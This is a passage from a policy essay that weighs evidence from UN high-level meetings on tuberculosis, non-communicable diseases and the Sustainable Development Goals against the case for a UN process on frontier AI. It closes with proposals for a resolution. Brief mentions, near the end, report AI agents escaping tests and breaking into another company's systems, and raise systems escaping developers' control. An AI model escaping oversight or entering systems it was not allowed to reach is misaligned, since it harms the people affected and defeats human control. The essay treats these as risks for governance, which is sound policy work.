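The 2018 meeting on tuberculosis suggests that measurable targets are not enough. Its declaration contained four measurable targets for 2022, but its sponsors had not built much agreement beforehand. The table shows three of the targets, with results from WHO (2024), PAHO's *Tuberculosis response recovering from pandemic but accelerated efforts needed to meet new* (2023) and CIDRAP's *WHO sees some signs of progress in fight against tuberculosis*.

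| Target | Promised | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| People treated, 2018–2022 | 40 million | 34 million (84%) |
| People given preventive treatment, 2018–2022 | 30 million | 15.5 million (52%) |
| Yearly money for diagnosis, treatment and prevention by 2022 | $13 billion | $5.8 billion (45%) |

COVID-19 explains some of the shortfall. Diagnoses fell sharply in 2020 and 2021, and India, Indonesia and the Philippines accounted for more than 60 percent of the drop. Diagnoses in all three had recovered by 2022, when health services worldwide diagnosed 7.5 million people, the most since WHO began counting in 1995. But Rodi and colleagues found that even before the pandemic, infections and deaths were falling at about the same pace as before the meeting. China, India and four other countries had made notable commitments, but the Global Fund's payments for tuberculosis had been falling since 2017.

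The second high-level meeting, in 2023, set higher targets, including funding of $22 billion a year by 2027. *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (Shetty, 2026) reports that funding in 2025 was $6.6 billion, 30 percent of that target. In 2017, the year before the first meeting, it was $6.1 billion. If both figures cover the same spending, funding rose about 8 percent over eight years that included two high-level meetings, which is less than inflation.

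Health has improved more than the funding figures suggest. Deaths fell 35 percent, from 1.74 million in 2015 to 1.13 million in 2025. The rate of new cases fell by only 14 percent over the same decade, short of the 50 percent that WHO's strategy had called for. Neither figure shows what the UN meetings contributed.

The targets did make failure easy to see. A result of 15.5 million clearly misses a target of 30 million, whereas governments can argue for years about whether they have "meaningfully" reduced antibiotic use on farms. Donors were not embarrassed enough to pay, but campaigners could cite the shortfall.

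The drug resistance and tuberculosis cases also suggest that broad agreement and numerical targets, two of the five conditions, work against each other, although the HIV process had both. Sponsors can win broad agreement by leaving out targets, as they did for drug resistance in 2016, or include targets and risk losing some of that agreement.

### Four meetings on non-communicable diseases

The General Assembly held high-level meetings on cancer, diabetes, heart disease and lung disease in 2011, 2014, 2018 and 2025. These meetings are a good test of whether repetition helps, partly because WHO has surveyed health ministries about these diseases since 2001. All 194 WHO members answered the 2021 survey. An official in each ministry filled it in. WHO asked for documents to support some answers and checked others against its own records.

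WHO's *Assessing national capacity for the prevention and control of noncommunicable diseases* (2023) compares the 160 countries that answered every round from 2010.

| Share of the 160 countries with | 2010 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| A unit or department responsible for these diseases | 88% | 97% |
| At least one full-time professional in it | 79% | 95% |
| Money for prevention and health promotion | 82% | 88% |
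| Money for surveillance and evaluation | 72% | 84% |

Most countries already had a unit before the first UN meeting, so most of these units did not result from the meetings. The increase in staff is larger, and most of it came by 2015. Having one full-time professional is a low standard for a ministry dealing with the causes of three-quarters of the world's deaths, but it is better evidence of national expertise than having a plan.

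Countries appointed staff and adopted plans more readily than they provided money. In 2021 every low-income country had a full-time professional working on these diseases, compared with 91 percent of high-income countries. But only 56 percent of low-income countries reported government funding for treatment, compared with 96 percent of high-income ones. In WHO's African region, the share of countries with a working policy on heart disease rose from 13 to 63 percent between 2010 and 2021, while the share with money for prevention stayed at around 70 percent. The survey asked whether money was available but not how much, so these figures may overstate governments' financial commitment.

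In 2021, 68 percent of all WHO members had a working plan that covered several of these diseases and their causes, down six percentage points from 2019, partly because governments had not immediately replaced expired plans. Only 46 percent had a working body that included ministries other than health, although tobacco taxes and food advertising rules usually depend on those ministries.

In the 2011 declaration, governments promised to find "adequate, predictable and sustained" money, and they repeated the promise in almost the same words in 2014 and 2018 (Collins, Karapici and Berlina, *Investing in Addressing NCDs and Mental Health Conditions*, 2025). Aid for these diseases rose from $548 million in 2011 to $825 million in 2017, but that was only about 2 percent of all health aid, and the share was still below 2.3 percent in 2023. Collins and her colleagues estimate that poorer countries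 need about $18 billion a year in new spending.

Early death rates also give little sign that the meetings helped. A 30-year-old's chance of dying from one of these diseases before the age of 70 fell from 23 percent in 2000 to 18 percent in 2019, according to the United Nations' *Progress on the prevention and control of non-communicable diseases and the promotion* (2025). But the decline was less than half as fast after 2015, by which time two high-level meetings had taken place, as it was before. Only 19 countries and territories were on track for the 2030 target. The decline might have slowed even more without the meetings, since populations were gaining weight.

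Consensus failed at the fourth meeting, on 25 September 2025. US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the declaration went too far on taxing unhealthy products, and objected to what he called "destructive gender ideology" and a claimed right to abortion. Yet Health Policy Watch's *Near Unanimous Adoption of UN Declaration on NCDs and Mental Health* (2025) points out that governments only had to "consider" taxes on tobacco and alcohol, and that the text did not mention abortion. Negotiators had already weakened the tax language, so softening a text may not satisfy a government that has decided to object.

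The Assembly's president then put the declaration to a vote. On 15 December, 175 states voted for it, the United States and Argentina voted against, and Paraguay abstained. The American objection delayed adoption by less than three months, and the text kept its targets for 2030, including 150 million fewer tobacco users. The Assembly can therefore adopt a declaration over a powerful state's objection. It is less clear whether it can raise the money without that state, because the United States has long been the largest donor to global health.

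### What the Sustainable Development Goals changed

The General Assembly adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals in 2015, with 169 targets on subjects from hunger to the oceans. In 2022 a team of 61 scholars published a review of more than 3,000 studies of the goals' political effects. They looked for changes in how people talk, in laws and policies, and in institutions, such as new departments or programmes.

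Researchers found that the Sustainable Development Goals had mostly changed how people talk. Governments cited the goals in policy documents, and 176 countries had presented voluntary reports on their progress at the UN. Some countries set up coordinating offices. But there was little evidence that governments had moved money because of the goals, and they tended to choose the goals that matched what they already wanted to do. Paraguay's development plan for 2030, for example, dated from 2014, a year before the goals were adopted.

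The reporting helped governments learn from one another, and campaigners used the goals to hold their own governments to account. The studies covered less than six years, so the scholars left open whether new language might be a first step towards larger changes. With 169 targets, a government could always find one it was doing well on. A declaration on AI with three or four specific requests would make that harder.

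Most governments have so far changed only what they say about AI. The 128 speeches that mentioned it in September 2026 are the same kind of result as the references to the goals.

### Where AI is harder and where it is easier

On paper, AI meets Rodi and colleagues' conditions better than tuberculosis did. Guterres is personally committed, the Security Council has held four formal meetings, and well-known scientists have called AI a threat to security. But AI lacks broad agreement and measurable targets, and getting both seems hard while the United States rejects international control.

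The conditions leave out several differences that may matter more. A health ministry that treats one more HIV patient does some good whatever its neighbours do, but a country without an AI industry can do little alone to stop a foreign company from losing control of a system. It can still protect its hospitals and power grid, secure dangerous pathogens, decide who answers a warning at night and refuse to buy untested systems. Most of these measures prepare for harm that begins elsewhere, so politicians have the same weak incentives to fund them as they have to fund pandemic preparedness.

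Governments also hold less of the relevant information about AI than they did about HIV treatment. UNAIDS could ask a ministry how many patients it was treating because the ministry ran or supervised the clinics. A few companies hold most of what governments need to know about frontier AI, and Australia's public learned about the intrusion into its health database three months late. If the UN sent all 193 members the same questions about dangerous behaviour in AI systems, most could only repeat what they had read. They could still say what they had decided and prepared, and the few states with leading developers could also report what companies had told them.

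Changing how companies build frontier AI is easier in one respect than slowing drug resistance, because governments mainly need to persuade or oblige a small group of firms rather than change the habits of millions of doctors, patients and farmers. Most of these firms are in the United States and China, so those two governments could do most of this without waiting for a UN consensus. But each of them can also refuse, and then agreement among the other 191 UN members would achieve much less, as with the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

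The other governments also have some leverage. Frontier developers want to sell in Europe, so the EU's rules affect American companies. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply equipment or memory chips that the AI industry needs. A position taken by one of these governments, or shared by many smaller buyers, could change a company's plans. If frontier systems become cheap enough to build or copy in many countries, governments will lose the advantage of having only a few countries to deal with. They will then face something closer to the problem behind Resolution 1540, where a smuggler can use the country with the weakest law.

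AI also changes faster than the UN usually works. The Assembly reviewed tuberculosis after five years and drug resistance after eight. Between the Security Council's AI meetings of September 2025 and September 2026, AI agents escaped from tests and broke into another company's systems. If diplomats agreed in 2027 on a threshold of computing power above which developers must run extra tests, the threshold could miss dangerous systems by 2029.

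The UN can publish evidence much faster than it can agree on a text. Its scientific panel issued a first report within five months of being appointed. Negotiators could therefore agree on duties that will not quickly become outdated, such as telling other governments within a fixed time that an AI system has escaped, and let a technical body update the definitions every year. Governments may resist this because whoever sets the definitions decides which companies have to comply.

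The most important difference may be that HIV donors could buy an effective treatment. The antiretroviral drugs available in 2001 kept people alive. There is not yet an equally reliable protection against losing control of AI, though more money can buy tests, better computer security, staff and perhaps research that leads to a solution.

National expertise on AI would be cheap by the standards of global health. Ten regional institutes, each with the budget Canada promised its own, would cost C$100 million a year, a small fraction of what the world spends on tuberculosis. But Britain and the United States have cut aid, and very few people know how to test a frontier system. An institute in Nairobi or Kingston would have to compete for these testers with the companies whose models it was testing, and would still need those companies' permission to access the models.

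American opposition does more damage on AI than it did on non-communicable diseases. The United States brought AIDS to the Security Council, drafted Resolution 1540 and paid for much of the HIV treatment that followed, so two of the processes with the most follow-through had its support from the start. On AI it leads the opposition and is home to most of the companies that would have to change. The General Assembly can outvote the United States but cannot make Congress pass a law. But American positions do change, as the votes on autonomous weapons showed, so this opposition may not last.

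### The case for asking the UN anyway

The UN can ask for positions from governments that nobody else is asking. About 170 of its members did not sign the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and most of those are outside the G7 and G20 and were not part of the Paris declaration. If an AI system disrupted banks in forty countries, ministers there would have to decide within hours whom to call, what to disconnect and whether to believe a foreign company. A government that had already answered such questions in writing would have a better chance of reacting sensibly.

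There is fairly good evidence that a UN request can help states form positions. One such request probably prompted Kazakhstan and Kenya to publish positions on cyber law. Nearly every government eventually reported on HIV, which is more governments than any summit of willing states has reached.

Supporters also argue that UN rules would have more legitimacy. If twenty mostly rich countries set limits on frontier AI, others may suspect them of protecting their own lead, even if the safety argument is sincere. A rule that every government had a chance to amend would be harder to dismiss, particularly if it involved inspections or restrictions on chips. This is plausible, but there is limited support for it in past cases. No nuclear-armed state joined the nuclear ban despite its General Assembly mandate, and Russia's draft on AI divided the membership despite its praise for the UN.

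In the short run, the views of 170 governments without frontier developers make little difference to what the developers do. But these governments buy AI and host data centres, and they will vote on the common understandings in 2027. If they have no position of their own by then, they will probably follow their bloc or a powerful ally.

### The case against

Delay is the most serious danger. A government that doesn't want to regulate can say it is waiting for the UN, and an opponent can keep the talks going without agreeing to anything. States needed twelve years to agree on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Twelve years of similar talks on frontier AI could be worse than no talks if parliaments used them as an excuse to wait.

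There is little sign so far of this happening with AI. The EU passed its AI Act while the UN was negotiating the Global Digital Compact, and the US and China agreed on their incident channel without waiting for the UN. The danger would grow if the Assembly opened treaty negotiations, because companies could then lobby against national laws by saying that a treaty was coming. A request for written views gives them a much weaker argument.

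Most of the evidence suggests that a UN process on AI is more likely to produce shallow texts than delay. Examples include the drug-resistance plans without budgets, the three identical promises on non-communicable diseases and the limited effect of the Sustainable Development Goals. An AI declaration could easily lead every government to promise a national strategy, and sixty of them might buy nearly the same one from consultants. Ministers might then believe they had dealt with the problem. An empty plan can help a later official who wants to fill it, but that possibility is a poor reason to spend two years negotiating.

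Bloc politics could also draw attention away from the subject, much as procedure did in the vote on Russia's draft. A small mission that lets its bloc speak for it still has to choose between meetings, and its one digital expert can't negotiate in New York and write a plan for the power grid in the same week.

Asking states for positions too early is also risky, because officials who don't yet understand frontier AI may copy an ally's answer and then feel obliged to defend it. Governments defended some of the positions they took on HIV in 2001 for twenty years. This is an argument for paying for advice before the deadline rather than delaying it, since waiting until every ministry is ready would take years.

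### Smaller coalitions and direct deals

A small group of states can agree on a text first and take it to the UN later. In September 2007 the heads of government of the Caribbean Community met in Port of Spain for the world's first summit on non-communicable diseases and made 27 commitments. In *Regional and global impacts of the 2007 Port-of-Spain Declaration on noncommunicable diseases*, Kirton, Knight and colleagues (2019) compared these with the 205 commitments they counted in the UN's 2011 declaration and found that 56 percent of the UN's commitments had at least one Caribbean forerunner. That is a large share for a group of small countries, though some of the ideas were already common in public health. Caribbean influence on the later UN meetings was weaker.

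The same governments were slower to carry out their own commitments at home. Kirton and colleagues scored each country on each commitment a year after the summit, from −1 (doing nothing or the opposite) to +1 (full compliance). The average was below zero for 18 of the 27 commitments, including a ban on selling tobacco to children (−0.64). The leaders had provided no new money. A year is a short time to pass a law, and the score for putting the international tobacco treaty into national law rose from −0.07 to +0.45 by the fifth year.

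The governments that signed the Call could do for AI what the Caribbean Community did in its case, and they start from a better position because some of them already have testing institutes. They could agree on a definition of a serious incident, test it among themselves and then ask the Assembly to put it to all member states. The summits that began at Bletchley Park followed the first half of this process, but no one has yet asked the other 170 governments to respond to the results.

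Direct deals are even faster, and the US-China deal covers the two countries with the leading developers. It probably matters more for preventing an accident in the next year or two than anything the Assembly could adopt. But either side can abandon it, and it doesn't prepare Brazil or Indonesia for an incident.

The UN therefore looks like a reasonable addition to these smaller arrangements but a poor substitute for them. It is better placed to get many governments to form a view, but it has much less power over the companies and countries that build frontier AI.

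### What to put in the resolution

The UN should first ask governments for written views on a few questions that they could answer differently. Should a developer have to report when a system escapes its control, and if so, to whom and within how many hours? Would the government let foreign experts check? Each state should answer for itself, even if its bloc also replies, and the Secretary-General should publish the answers before negotiations start. A deadline seems to help. Governments answered the request on autonomous weapons, which had one, much more readily than the open-ended request on cyber law, although the weapons question was also easier.

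After that, governments need a short reporting form that stays the same from one round to the next. It should cover how many people work full-time on assessing advanced AI, how much the government spent on them last year, and when it last practised responding to an incident. These answers are harder to inflate and easier to check. The form should not include a question on whether a country has an AI strategy, because nearly every country will soon be able to answer yes. WHO's survey on non-communicable diseases would be far more informative if it recorded the number of professionals in each ministry rather than whether there was at least one. States with frontier developers should fill in an extra page on the incidents that companies have reported to them.

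Many governments could not complete such a form honestly without help, so the money for expertise should arrive before the first deadline. Regional centres are the most realistic option for countries that can't afford their own, provided the experts work for the governments and not for a developer. Funding would not necessarily buy donors agreement. The African Union, for example, rejected Canada's view on sovereignty after Canadian-funded training. The funding needs to last several years and come from more than one country, to avoid the problems faced by laboratories that depended on Britain's Fleming Fund.

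The resolution should also set a date for the review. The 2016 declaration on drug resistance had none, and eight years passed before the next meeting. But a date is not enough, because governments can use a review to repeat an old promise, as they did on non-communicable diseases. Delegations should see each country's previous answers beside its new ones. For AI, the interval should be two years at most, with the scientific panel's annual report in between. If Toravia, the invented country, reported no full-time specialists in 2027 and still had none in 2029, another delegation could ask why. Toravia's ambassador might reply, in front of the donors, that the promised money never came.
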